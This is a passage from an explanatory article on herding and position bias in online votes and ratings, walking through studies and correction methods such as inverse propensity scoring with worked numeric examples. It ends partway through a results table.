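The comment results are less reliable than the post results. The program was supposed to give each treatment the same probability, but the final data contain 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted ones and 28,952 controls. Random assignment would practically never produce groups that uneven, and the three groups of posts were almost equal in size. If comments dropped out of the data at different rates across groups, the groups may have differed in ways other than the false vote.

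Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, separated the effects of social signals, content and position more directly, using paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. After controlling for an item's content and position, they found that visible social signals affected its popularity about half as much as content and position did. This suggests that correcting for position matters more than hiding the numbers, at least in a setting like theirs.

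### The first rating of a beer

Lederrey and West (2018), in *When Sheep Shop*, looked for herding without adding false ratings. They used BeerAdvocate and RateBeer, two websites where users score beers and which prominently display the average rating so far. Among beers with at least five ratings on each site, 254 happened to receive a very good first rating on one site (top 15% of first ratings) and a very bad one on the other (bottom 15%). Comparing the same beer across the two sites rules out its quality as an explanation for later differences.

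A beer's second rating was about half a standard deviation higher on the site where its first had been very good, and the gap stayed roughly that large through the fifth rating. A standard deviation here is the typical spread of ratings on a site in a given year. For beers with at least 20 ratings, the overall average was still 0.28 standard deviations higher on that site.

Some of that last gap may be arithmetic, because the overall average apparently includes the first rating. If the two first ratings were three standard deviations apart, they would add 3/20 = 0.15 to the gap for a beer with 20 ratings on each site, and 0.02 for a beer with 150. The gaps in the second to fifth ratings do not have this problem.

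Differences in taste between the sites are harder to rule out. About 74% of BeerAdvocate's users were American, compared with 38% of RateBeer's. If a beer suited one audience better, both its first rating and its later ones would tend to be higher on that site, even without herding. Lederrey and West found that, for the most common beer styles and brewing countries, neither site was much more likely to give the higher first rating. That makes a general preference, such as one for American beers, an unlikely explanation, but the two audiences could still disagree about individual beers. Experiments that assign votes at random give stronger evidence of cause and effect, but the beer study shows how long an ordinary early opinion might matter.

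### Hiding the score, or waiting to show it

The first Music Lab experiment also tested hiding counts. Songs appeared in random positions for everybody, and downloads were more equal and more predictable among people who saw no counts. Glenski and Weninger describe a study in which Wu and Huberman compared two rating platforms, one of which hid earlier ratings until the user had voted. Ratings on that platform followed regular patterns, while opinions on the other tended to be either neutral or strongly polarised. Since these were different platforms with different users, the comparison is weaker evidence than the Music Lab experiment.

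Hiding a number removes its direct influence on people who would have seen it, but doesn't change a ranking that uses the number. If Reddit had hidden its scores during the experiment but kept the same ranking, a false upvote would still have moved a post up and brought it more viewers.

Users also lose information that may be useful. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city who picks a busy restaurant because other people probably know more. In Hogg and Lerman's experiment, social signals reduced the effort people spent evaluating items without lowering the quality of their recommendations.

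As a compromise, Lederrey and West propose hiding a product's ratings until it has ten. The first ten reviewers would judge independently, and the eleventh would see an average with about a third of the random error of a single rating (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). Later reviewers might still herd, but towards a better estimate. Lederrey and West did not test the idea, but they suggest an A/B test.

In their own data, only 22% of the beers on BeerAdvocate and 24% of those on RateBeer had ten or more ratings, so a ten-rating minimum would have left more than three quarters of each catalogue without a visible score. Lowering the minimum to five ratings would still have hidden the scores of 66% and 62% of the beers, respectively, and the first average that users saw would have been less reliable.

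## Recovering quality from votes and ratings already swayed

Hiding or delaying a score protects only future votes. A site that has displayed scores for years already has a history of swayed votes. Several methods try to estimate from that history what people would have chosen without influence, or if every item had been equally visible. Vote totals alone don't show how much of an item's lead came from quality, so each method needs an extra assumption, and its results can be badly wrong when that assumption fails.

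### Votes under equal display

Lerman and Hogg (2010) developed an early version of the idea in *Using a Model of Social Dynamics to Predict Popularity of News*, which studied Digg, a news site where users voted on stories. They modeled the rate at which a story collects votes as the number of people who find it multiplied by the chance that each of them votes for it, which they called the story's interest. They estimated how many people would find a story from the site's layout, which put 15 stories on a page, and from how many readers could find it through friends. They then used the story's early votes to estimate its interest and predict its final vote total.

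The estimate depends on accurate visibility figures. The model assumes that 30% of visitors look at the list of new submissions. If a new story gets 6 votes while 100 people visit, and nobody finds it through friends, then 30 people saw it and its interest is 20%. If only 15% of visitors look at that list, its interest is actually 40%, and the model would wrongly rank it below a front-page story with 30% interest.

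Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, estimated visibility from the votes themselves. He defined an article's quality as the relative score it would get if the site showed every article to the same number of people, with no social signals. He recorded positions and votes on Hacker News, a technology news site, and in several Reddit communities every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. Position clearly affected final scores. Among articles that entered Hacker News's main ranking within half an hour of submission and with exactly three upvotes, those that landed on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that landed on the second.

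His full model gives the expected number of votes in a ten-minute interval as

exp(position effect + quality + a × age + b × log(current score)).

The exponential of a sum is a product, so each position multiplies an article's expected votes by a fixed factor. Poisson regression finds the effects that make the recorded vote counts most likely, assuming the counts vary around their expected values as random arrivals would.

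The estimate is possible because the same article appears in several positions during its life. If article A gets 8 votes per interval in slot 1 and 4 in slot 10, an article in slot 10 appears to get half the votes it would get in slot 1. Article B, which gets 5 votes per interval in slot 10, would then have got 10 in slot 1, so the model ranks it above A.

This assumes that A's appeal did not change as it fell in the ranking. If slot 10 gets 80% as many views as slot 1, and the rest of A's drop in votes came from the news going stale, then B would have got only 6.25 votes in slot 1, and A was the better article when fresh. The age term corrects for staleness only if all articles go stale at the same rate, which is unlikely when breaking news is mixed with programming tutorials.

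Stoddard tested the method on the Music Lab data. He fitted a version of the model to the eight worlds that displayed download counts and used it to predict downloads in the version without counts, where people chose without that cue. The predictions were too low overall but matched the real downloads closely after rescaling, which is sufficient because his definition of quality requires only relative numbers. The task was easier than the one on Reddit, because the same song had by chance landed in different positions in different worlds, while a Reddit post has only one history.

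Because Reddit also ranks posts by score, the model could not always separate the effect of a post's score from the effect of its position. For r/news and r/pics, it estimated that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50. Stoddard dropped the score term for those two communities, so any herding there remains mixed into the other estimates.

Popularity tracked estimated quality better than he had expected. The rank correlation was 0.80 on Hacker News and 0.54 to 0.75 in the five Reddit communities, compared with 0.57 in the Music Lab. Mediocre articles rarely became the most popular. However, the same votes go into both the quality estimate and the final score, so a lucky burst of votes raises both and probably inflates the correlation.

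The result also leaves out posts that almost nobody saw. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. Some good posts on Reddit succeeded only after being resubmitted. Of the videos that became popular on r/videos and had over a million views on YouTube, only 59% had succeeded on their first submission. How closely popularity reflects quality remains disputed. *GuessTheKarma* (2018), a paper on social rating systems, cites research that found only a weak link and research that found a fairly strong one.

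### Using the order of the votes

Stoddard's model predicts how many votes an article gets. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, instead model whether each vote is positive or negative, given the answer's rank and earlier votes at that moment. Their data come from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In the model, the log-odds of an upvote are

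quality + λ × (share of earlier votes that were positive) + β/(1 + rank) + a term for the answer's length,

where λ measures herding and β measures position bias. After fitting the model, they estimate each answer's quality by averaging its predicted votes over different ranks and earlier votes, so that its actual history no longer gives it an advantage.

The order of votes therefore matters. In one of their small tests, an answer that got three upvotes followed by three downvotes had an estimated quality of −0.146, while one whose three upvotes and three downvotes alternated had −0.118. The downvotes on the first answer went against a positive majority, so they count as stronger evidence. In another test, three upvotes in second place counted slightly more (0.486) than three in first place (0.466).

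The correction assumes that, apart from the answer's length, nothing affects both its standing (its rank and earlier votes) and the next vote. An author's reputation could easily affect both. Suppose half of voters would approve of a well-known author's answer on its merits, a log-odds of 0, and the author's name adds 1. The approval rate rises to 73%, and the model counts the extra approval as quality. It would then rank this answer above a better, equally visible answer by a stranger, which has a true quality of 0.5 and 62% approval.

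The single herding coefficient also makes a positive majority push votes up as strongly as a negative one pushes them down. Muchnik and colleagues found lasting herding only after false upvotes, so a symmetric correction could be wrong in at least one direction.

Liu and colleagues had no votes cast without cues to use as a test, so they compared their rankings with the sentiment of users' comments and with helpfulness scores from GPT-4o, a language model. Their method agreed with comment sentiment better than both net votes and an earlier vote-history model did in 74% of the 120 largest communities, and with GPT-4o's scores in 75%. But agreement was still low. In the politics community, the rank correlation with comment sentiment rose from 0.03 for net votes to 0.17, and with GPT-4o's scores from 0.08 to 0.26. The two measures aren't independent, since GPT-4o was also given the comments,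 and the commenters could see the votes.

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data, where they knew the true quality. They generated these data from their own model, which favours their method, yet the rank correlation between its estimates and true quality was only 0.36 to 0.56 in the eight communities they report in detail.

### Asking the same people twice

Krishnan and others compared the ratings people gave before and after seeing the average. They collected 9,390 ratings on the California Report Card, a site meant to encourage political engagement. They used a statistical test based on the ranks of the changes to check whether the shifts were consistent with social influence. If so, they fitted a polynomial to predict how people would have rated without that influence, choosing it with a criterion that penalises unnecessary terms.

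A straight line shows how such a correction works. If people move 40% of the way from their own opinion to the displayed average, then

final rating = 0.6 × own opinion + 0.4 × average.

Someone who gives 4.2 stars after seeing an average of 3 must have started from (4.2 − 1.2)/0.6 = 5 stars, so the correction adds back the 0.8 stars lost to seeing the average.

This assumes that people who have already answered shift as much as people who see the average first. Those who have already answered may shift less, because they want to be consistent with their first answer. If the two-stage test measures a 20% shift when ordinary visitors shift by 40%, the formula corrects 4.2 to (4.2 − 0.6)/0.8 = 4.5, which leaves 0.5 of the 0.8-star bias uncorrected.

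The fitted models reduced the measured bias by 76.3%, with a normalised prediction error of 12.8%. People gave their first ratings without seeing an average, so those ratings allow a direct check, which is stronger evidence than a comparison with comments. But the check covers only people who rated twice, and a site with only old ratings would have to run a new experiment to use the method.

### Separating herding from value in old ratings

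In *Quantifying Herding Effects in Crowd Wisdom* (2014), Wang and colleagues try to separate herding from a product's inherent value using only customer ratings collected over time. Their model also uses a product's early ratings to predict how its ratings will develop.

Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compare their own method with this one in *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems*, and their equations show how such a separation can work. As in the straight-line example, each rating blends the displayed average with the person's own opinion, which nobody has recorded. Someone who gives a 4.4 beside a displayed average of 5 might think 4.4 and ignore the display, or think 3.5 and move 60% of the way towards 5. If the displayed average later drops to 4 and new ratings stay at 4.4, people are probably ignoring it. If new ratings fall to 3.8, the 60% explanation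 fits, since 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 3.8.

The second conclusion depends on the product staying the same. If the manufacturer switched to cheaper parts, honest opinions might have fallen from 4.4 to 3.8 without any herding. The calculation would still give 60% herding and a value of 3.5, which is lower than honest opinions were before or after the switch.

The estimated quality also depends on how strong herding is assumed to be. Xie and colleagues model the weight people give the crowd as a curve that approaches 1 as ratings accumulate, which they chose for comparability with Wang and colleagues' model. If the curve's growth parameter is 0.1, people give the crowd 46% of the weight after 10 ratings and 99% after 50. Later ratings then contain almost no information about the product, so the estimate depends on the first few dozen buyers.

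Xie and colleagues' method predicted later ratings more accurately than Wang and colleagues' method on reviews from Amazon, Google Local, TripAdvisor and Yelp. A third method, which also accounts for people reacting against the average, did best on Google Local and TripAdvisor. All of these tests measure how well a model predicts ratings given under influence, so a model can do well on them and still be wrong about what people would have said if no earlier ratings had been displayed.

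### Rating rules that settle on the right answer

Xie and colleagues also show that a displayed score can correct itself in their model, where each new rating follows the displayed distribution of ratings with some probability and otherwise reflects the person's own opinion. They prove that the displayed distribution converges to the true distribution of opinions with probability 1 if the site weights ratings suitably and the probability of following stays below a fixed limit less than 1. This holds even if a finite number of ratings are fake.

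Each rating gets a share of the displayed score when it arrives. For the weighting to be suitable, these shares must add up to infinity and their squares to a finite number. A simple average, with shares of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, meets both conditions. A rule that always gives the newest rating 10% fails the second, and its score never stops fluctuating. If each rating has half the weight of the one before, the first condition fails and the earliest ratings permanently dominate the score.

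Convergence can be slow. Suppose a hotel's guests would give it 4 stars on average, but its first rating is a 1. If every later guest gives a rating halfway between their own opinion and the displayed average, a simple average will be about 3.66 after 100 ratings, compared with 3.97 without herding. Weighting each rating by its place in the sequence, so that the hundredth counts 100 times as much as the first, brings the expected score to 3.94. When nobody herds, this weighting increases random error to about that of a simple average of 75 ratings.

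A site should therefore favour recent ratings only as much as its herding justifies. Xie and colleagues fitted their model to 284 Amazon products and 111 TripAdvisor hotels, each with at least 2,000 ratings, and estimated an average herding strength of 0.37 on Amazon and 0.42 on TripAdvisor. Of the weights they tried, the best were each rating's sequence number raised to the power 0.5 on Amazon and 0.8 on TripAdvisor, which improved the speed of convergence by 41% and 62%. Speed here is a term in a mathematical guarantee about the error. For the same guarantee, Amazon would need roughly 29% fewer ratings and TripAdvisor roughly 38% fewer. These figures come from the fitted model, which Xie and colleagues did not check against ratings given without earlier ratings on display.

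The guarantee also depends on herding being unrelated to opinion. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, show that if people with low opinions are easier to sway than people with high ones, or the reverse, the average settles in the wrong place. In their basic model, the long-run average is

true average − Cov(influence, opinion)/(1 − average influence),

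where the covariance is positive if people with higher opinions are easier to sway.

Suppose half of a restaurant's guests are fans who would give it 5 stars whatever average is displayed, and half are critics who would give it 2 stars but move 80% of the way towards the displayed average. The true average is 3.5, but the score settles at 4.5, because the critics then give 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4 and the fans give 5, which average to 4.5. Giving recent ratings more weight only brings the score to 4.5 sooner. A rival that everyone would give 4 stars settles at 4, so it ranks below the first restaurant despite having a higher true average.

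If influence also depends on the displayed score, the score may settle at more than one value. Suppose the same guests, half of them fans whose opinion is 5 and half critics whose opinion is 2, copy the displayed score when it is more than 1.5 stars from their own opinion and otherwise give their own. If the first guest gives 2, later critics also give 2 and fans copy the display, so the score stays at 2. If the first guest gives 5, it likewise stays at 5.

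Columbia Business School's *How Much Should We Trust Online Ratings* describes raters who push against the current average, exaggerating their scores to move it towards the one they think a product deserves. In the model it reports, this can also leave the long-run average above or below the true one, though the effect tends to be limited.

### Finding the recommender's influence in a table of ratings

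A recommender can distort ratings even if it displays no scores, because it determines which items people rate. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) tries to detect this distortion from a single table of users' ratings of items, without dates or a record of what the system recommended.

They assume that the recommender suggests items similar to those a user has already rated, and that users accept with a constant probability. Each round of recommendations then strengthens the patterns that are already strong in the table, such as the tendency of people who like one Western to like others. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table into such patterns and gives each a strength. Under Sinha and colleagues' assumptions,

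observed strength = true strength/(1 − α × true strength²),

where α, between 0 and 1, measures the feedback. With α = 1, patterns with true strengths of 0.5 and 0.8 appear as 0.67 and 2.22, so a ratio of 1.6 grows to 3.3. Solving the equation for the true strength reverses the effect.

But if there was no recommender and tastes really had strengths of 0.67 and 2.22, the method would still shrink them to 0.5 and 0.8, treating the difference as an effect of recommendations. The correction depends on assuming that feedback of this form, with a known α, produced the excess. Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 for all their real data.

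To find affected ratings, they compare each item's observed ratings with the corrected ones and look for points that stray from a straight line. This worked well in simulations, where they knew which ratings the recommender had caused. On real data, they report that the share of ratings that appeared to be affected was 27% on Netflix, 28% to 38% in three sets of film ratings from MovieLens, and 4% to 5% in two sets of joke ratings from Jester, a site with no feedback loop.

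They also report 11% for a Music Lab dataset they describe as having no download counts and 15% for one with counts. The datasets have 7,149 and 7,192 users, which add up to the 14,341 participants in the first two Music Lab experiments. The datasets therefore appear to be those two experiments, and most participants in both saw counts. If so, the datasets compare songs in random order with songs sorted by downloads, and they do not test the method against choices made without a cue.

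Sinha and colleagues were surprised that two beer-rating sites scored 22% and 15%, compared with 12% for a set of food ratings. They suggest that features such as alcohol content may influence how people rate drinks. If so, the method can mistake shared tastes of this kind for a recommender's influence.

The same problem affects their results for individual films. Indian films had high scores on Netflix, and Sinha and colleagues attribute this to immigrants finding films from their home countries through recommendations. The scores could also be high because viewers searched for those films themselves and liked many of the same ones. A log of what Netflix had shown each user would help separate the two explanations.

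## Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Sinha and colleagues had to infer the recommender's influence from a table of ratings alone. A platform can usually do better, because it ran the ranking and can estimate how likely each user was to see each item. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) uses these probabilities, called propensities, to give more weight to clicks and ratings on items that users were unlikely to see. This compensates for the clicks and ratings that are missing because people never saw the item. Pollsters similarly give extra weight to answers from groups that rarely pick up the phone.

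### Why dividing by the propensity works

Suppose a model predicts how every user would rate every item. Its true loss is its average error over all pairs of a user and an item:

true loss = (1/N) × sum of error(u, i) over all N pairs.

Nobody can calculate the true average error, because most users have not rated most items. Averaging over the ratings that exist is misleading if people mostly rate things they like. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) demonstrate this in *Recommendations as Treatments*, using a table of film ratings whose gaps they had filled in so that they knew the true error. One set of predictions was perfect except that it gave five stars to some one-star films. Another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films, which is a much smaller mistake. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second, but averaging over observed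 ratings made the first set look better, with an error of 0.011 against 0.173, because few of the one-star ratings were in the data.

IPS divides each observed error by the propensity of that pair:

estimated loss = (1/N) × sum of error(u, i)/propensity(u, i) over the observed pairs.

A pair with a propensity of 0.3 enters this sum with probability 0.3, and its error is then divided by 0.3. Its average contribution is 0.3 × error/0.3 = error, the same as its contribution to the true loss. This holds for every pair, so the whole estimate is correct on average. In the film example, the IPS estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026.

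The proof requires every propensity to be correct and nonzero. If the system never shows a song to jazz fans, weighting can't recover what they think of it, because there are no ratings from them to weight.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, apply the idea to clicks. They score a ranking by adding up the positions of the relevant results, so a lower total is better, and they estimate this total from clicked results only:

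estimated total = sum of new position/propensity over the clicked results.

Dividing clicks by the propensity, the chance that a user saw the item, avoids having to decide whether a missing click means that the user disliked the item or never saw it. In the example of the two equally good posts, all users saw A and 30% saw B. B's 30 clicks therefore count as 30/0.3 = 100, the same as A's 100 clicks at a propensity of 1.

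Joachims and colleagues simulated clicks in which users saw the tenth result only 10% of the time and about a third of clicks were on irrelevant results. With more clicks, a ranker trained with IPS approached the quality of one trained on complete expert ratings, while an uncorrected ranker hardly improved. The simulated users behaved exactly as the correction assumes, so this result confirms the mathematics but is weak evidence of how well the correction works with real users.

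### When one click counts as a hundred

Weighted scores can be correct on average and still vary too much to rank posts reliably. Suppose post C is as good as A and B, but only 1% of visitors scroll far enough to see it. Of 1,000 visitors a day, about ten see C and one clicks. That click counts as 1/0.01 = 100, which is the correct score. But on about 37% of days nobody clicks and C scores 0, and on about 26% of days it gets at least two clicks and scores 200 or more. The standard deviation of C's score is about 100, compared with 18 for B's. If the feed has a hundred posts like C, ranking by one day's scores will put about two dozen of them above A by chance.

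Clipping limits the damage by setting a floor, τ, under the propensities:

weight = 1/max(propensity, τ).

With τ = 0.1, a click on C counts as 10 instead of 100. C's score then averages 10 with a standard deviation of 10, so it varies much less but is on average ten times too low. B's propensity is above the floor, so its score doesn't change. When Joachims and colleagues had few simulated clicks, the uncorrected ranker beat the plain IPS ranker, and clipping improved the IPS ranker.

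Normalised weights deal with a different source of noise, the number of observations that happen to arrive. The estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

normalised loss = (sum of error/propensity)/(sum of 1/propensity), both over the observed pairs.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, each with a propensity of 0.01, and every prediction is wrong by exactly one star. We expect ten ratings, but 14 arrive. Plain IPS gives 14 × 100/1,000 = 1.4 stars, while the normalised version gives 1,400/1,400 = 1. Normalising introduces a small bias. Schnabel and colleagues point out that it doesn't change which model training selects, because the denominator is the same for every model. Normalising therefore helps mainly with evaluation.

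Doubly robust estimators start with a guess of the error for every pair, usually from a second model, and use the observed pairs to correct the guesses:

doubly robust loss = (1/N) × [sum of guess over all pairs + sum of (error − guess)/propensity over the observed pairs].

For a pair with a true error of 2, a guessed error of 1.5 and a propensity of 0.01, plain IPS counts 200 if we observe the pair and 0 if we don't. The doubly robust version counts 1.5 + 0.5/0.01 = 51.5 if we observe it and 1.5 if we don't. Both average 2, but the doubly robust version varies a quarter as much. It is also less sensitive to wrong propensities. If we mistakenly use 0.02, plain IPS averages 1 and the doubly robust version averages 1.75. The doubly robust estimate is correct on average if either the guesses or the propensities are right, but it can be wrong if both are wrong.

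Weighting by the chance of being seen works more naturally for ratings than for clicks. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* that when a user rates an item, we know we have observed their opinion, but when a click is missing, we don't know whether they saw the item. Normalised weights have the same problem because their denominator includes items that people saw and ignored.

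### Estimating what people saw

The most direct way to measure position bias is to move results at random. Joachims and colleagues swap the top result with one further down and compare its click rates in the two positions. If 10% of users click a result in position 1 and 3% click it in position 2, the propensity of position 2 is 0.3 relative to position 1. Relative values are enough, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best. They did this for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles, down to position 21, where the relative propensity was about 0.12. A ranker trained with weights based on these propensities then beat the site's hand-tuned ranker in a live comparison.

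Random swaps make results worse for the people who receive them. Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018) measured this effect at Google in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, using the mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the clicked result. Shuffling the top three results in email search lowered it by 13.94%, and shuffling the top five in file search lowered it by 31.04%. Swapping only the first two results lowered it by 6.80% in email search and 12.44% in file search, while swapping neighbours further down had no significant effect. Multiplying the propensity ratios of neighbouring slots gives the propensity of any slot relative to the first, and these estimates agreed well with those from full shuffling. However, this method still requires swapping the first two results for some users.

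Wang and colleagues also estimated propensities from ordinary clicks. Their method assumes that

chance of a click = chance that the user looks at the slot × chance that the result is relevant.

The method starts with guesses for how likely users are to look at each slot and how likely each result is to be relevant. It uses these guesses to interpret every missing click, then updates them and repeats. Suppose a result currently has an estimated 10% chance of being relevant. If it gets no click in slot 1, where users always look, that chance drops to zero for that search. If it gets no click in slot 2, where 30% of users look, the chance drops only to 0.1 × 0.7/(1 − 0.03) = 7.2%, because the user probably never saw it. People rarely repeat the same search in their own email, so the method predicts relevance from features of the query and the document.

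A poor relevance model can bias this estimate. If the existing ranker puts good results first, and the new model doesn't capture what makes them good, it will attribute their extra clicks to the slot. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, do without a relevance model by using logs from several rankers. Platforms often run more than one, for example in an A/B test, and these rankers put the same result in different slots for the same query. Comparing the result's click rates across those slots gives the propensities without any new randomisation. But if one ranker serves mostly experts and the other mostly beginners, part of the difference in clicks will come from the users.

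For ratings, there is no slot to swap, because people choose what to rate. Schnabel and colleagues estimate how the chance of rating depends on the rating itself:

chance of rating an item that deserves r stars = (share of r among volunteered ratings × share of all pairs rated)/(share of r among all pairs).

Suppose users have rated 2% of all user-item pairs. Five-star ratings make up 40% of these ratings but would make up 10% if everyone rated everything, while one-star ratings would rise from 20% to 50%. The propensities are then 0.4 × 0.02/0.1 = 8% for five-star ratings and 0.2 × 0.02/0.5 = 0.8% for one-star ratings, so a one-star rating gets ten times the weight of a five-star one. Estimating the 10% and 50% requires a small random sample, in which people rate items they did not choose. Without one, Schnabel and colleagues predict the propensity from facts about the user and the item,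 such as age group or whether the shop promoted the item. This misses any influence the data don't record, such as a friend's recommendation.

Overestimating a propensity usually does less harm than underestimating it. If a pair's true propensity is 0.01, an estimate of 0.02 halves its contribution, while an estimate of 0.005 doubles it and makes it noisier. In simulations, Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small propensities still gave better rankings than no correction, but underestimating them could do harm.

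### When popularity replaces exposure

Many recommender datasets contain no record of what people saw. Zhu and colleagues note that methods for such data usually estimate an item's propensity from its share of the most popular item's interactions:

propensity = (item's interactions/most popular item's interactions)^β,

with β usually set to 1. This treats popularity as if exposure alone had caused it. Take the earlier case of two items with unequal appeal, in which A got 300 clicks from 1,000 viewers and B got 30 from 300. With the true propensities of 1 and 0.3, their clicks count as 300 and 100, which correctly shows that A is three times as appealing. With popularity as the propensity, B's is 30/300 = 0.1, and both items count as 300. The correction has removed A's real advantage along with its unfair one.

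This happens with any two items when β = 1, since dividing an item's clicks by a number proportional to those clicks always gives the same total. The model can still learn that jazz fans click on one album and metal fans on another, but not that one jazz album is better than another for everybody.

Zhu and colleagues are more worried about the noise. They argue that popularity underestimates the propensities of obscure items, which people also find through friends or by exploring, so clicks on these items get too much weight. Their remedy, bi-weighting, mixes each estimate with the average over all items:

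new propensity = (1 − α) × old propensity + α × average propensity.

For A and B, the average propensity is 0.55. With α = 0.5, the propensities become 0.775 and 0.325, and the clicks count as 387 and 92. This ratio of 4.2 to 1 is still too high, but it is closer to the true 3 to 1 than either the raw 10 to 1 or the fully corrected 1 to 1. In the progressive version, α falls from 1 to 0 during training, so the model first learns from nearly unweighted clicks and the correction gradually strengthens.

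On MovieLens film ratings, nDCG for the top 20 items was 0.120 without correction, 0.087 with plain IPS and 0.139 with progressive bi-weighting. On Netflix data, the corresponding scores were 0.123, 0.087 and 0.154. Clipped IPS did better than plain IPS on both datasets but clearly worse than bi-weighting. On Amazon books, plain IPS raised the score slightly, from 0.065 to 0.068, and progressive bi-weighting raised it to 0.083.

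These tests favour strong corrections. Zhu and colleagues built their Amazon test set so that every book appeared equally often, and the MovieLens and Netflix sets were partly balanced in the same way. A balanced set differs from random recommendations, which they say it imitates. If A and B were each shown to 1,000 random people, A would get 300 clicks and B 100, but a balanced test set contains the same number of clicks for both. A model can therefore score better by ignoring A's real advantage. Plain IPS did worse than no correction on MovieLens and Netflix even though the test favoured it, which suggests that extreme weights do serious damage. The corrections also made recommendations of popular items less accurate and those of rare items more accurate.

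### Tests on items shown at random

A fairer test uses ratings of items that neither the users nor a recommender chose. In the Yahoo R3 dataset, 15,400 users gave over 300,000 ratings to songs they had picked, and 5,400 of them also rated ten random songs each. Schnabel and colleagues built a smaller dataset, Coat, with 290 paid participants who looked for a coat in a simulated shop with 300 items. Each participant rated 24 coats they had explored and 16 random ones. With both datasets, researchers train the model on the chosen items and test it on the random ones.

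IPS reduced the mean squared error on Yahoo from 1.891 to 0.989, or from a typical error of 1.4 stars to 1.0. On Coat, the error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093. The larger improvement on Yahoo may come partly from how Schnabel and colleagues estimated the propensities. For Yahoo, they used 5% of the random ratings, so the corrected model used information about how low ratings of random songs usually are, which the uncorrected model did not have. For Coat, they used only facts about the shoppers and the coats.

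A model can also predict ratings better without choosing better songs. *Debias Can Be Unreliable* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) examines recall, the share of the items a user likes that make it into the recommended list. Researchers usually rank only the random test songs and check the top five. But being in the top five of ten random songs is roughly like being in the top 500 of Yahoo's 1,000 songs, and users don't scroll that far. The paper's alternative method ranks all 1,000 songs, finds the score needed to reach the top five, and calculates the share of a user's liked test songs that score at least that high. Because the test songs are a random sample, this gives the right recall on average.

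The new measure changed the ranking of methods on the Yahoo data. Under the usual test, an uncorrected model had a recall of 0.709, IPS 0.657 and a doubly robust method 0.720. Under the new one, their scores were 0.0131, 0.0095 and 0.0075, so both corrected methods did worse than the uncorrected model. Picking five songs at random would give 0.005. AutoDebias, which combines IPS with guesses for missing data and tunes the combination automatically, reached 0.0550.

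The measure's estimates were close to the true recall for all five methods tested on KuaiRec, a dataset of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos where the true recall is known because nearly every user-video pair has feedback. The usual test ranked the worst of the five methods first. On the full data, IPS was slightly better than no correction (0.0266 compared with 0.0257), so it does not fail on every dataset as it did on Yahoo. KuaiRand, a related dataset, includes videos shown at random, which allows the same kind of test as Yahoo R3.

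### Changing exposure and combined biases

Most of these methods give an item one propensity for the whole log. Suppose the system shows a new film to 2% of 1,000 users in its first week and 50% in its second, and 10% of those who see it each week click. The film gets 2 clicks and then 50. Dividing both counts by the average propensity of 0.26 gives about 8 and 192, as if interest had grown 25-fold. Using the correct propensity for each week gives 100 both times.

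Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring*, estimate a separate propensity for each item and time. Their weight is

weight = exp(−μ × time since the user's previous interaction)/max(propensity at that time, ε),

where μ sets how quickly the weight falls as the gap grows, and ε is a floor like the one in clipping. They have no exposure logs, so they assume that whenever a user clicked on an item, the system probably also showed a similar item, a popular item and the same item at nearly the same time. A network learns to tell these assumed exposures from random pairs of items and times.

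With a standard sequence model on MovieLens, the user's next item was in the top ten recommendations 47.3% of the time without correction, 51.2% with an earlier method based on inverse propensity scoring (IPS), and 53.2% with the time-aware weights. However, the test data came from ordinary logs, so a model that had only learned what the platform tends to show could also do well.

Popularity can also combine with other distortions. In *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that popular items have more ratings and also more high ratings. They replace each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item, instead of using propensities. If a hit film has ratings of 4, 5, 5 and 5, each 5 becomes 100 × 4/(4 + 1) = 80, as does each 3 for an obscure film with ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 3.

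The transformation increased coverage on MovieLens by 48% and coverage of the long tail by 85% for a method that recommends what similar users liked, while nDCG fell by 7.6%. On a set of book ratings, four of six algorithms gave more accurate and more even recommendations. The test ratings were just as skewed, so the measured losses may be overstated. But the transformation treats the two films in the example as equally good. If the hit has higher ratings because it is better, that information is lost, much as it is when popularity is used as the propensity.

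### Better click predictions, no better rankings

The largest public test of position correction comes from Baidu, a Chinese search company. Its dataset contains over 1.2 billion real search sessions, plus expert grades for about 400,000 query-document pairs. When Zou and others released it in 2022, they reported that standard corrections did not significantly beat a model trained on raw clicks.

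Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, repeated the original comparison because it had used position-bias values from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's data, and all its models had done worse than a random order. They removed placeholder documents, estimated the position bias, trained their own language model to represent the text and tuned each method separately. The table gives some of their results with this representation. The expert score is nDCG without the division by the best possible score, so it can exceed 1.

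| Training method | Expert score, top ten (higher is better) | Click-prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Each result separately, no correction | 7.55 | 0.221 |
| Each result separately, IPS | 7.44 | 0.214 |
| Each result separately, propensities learned from clicks | 7.66 | 0.215 |
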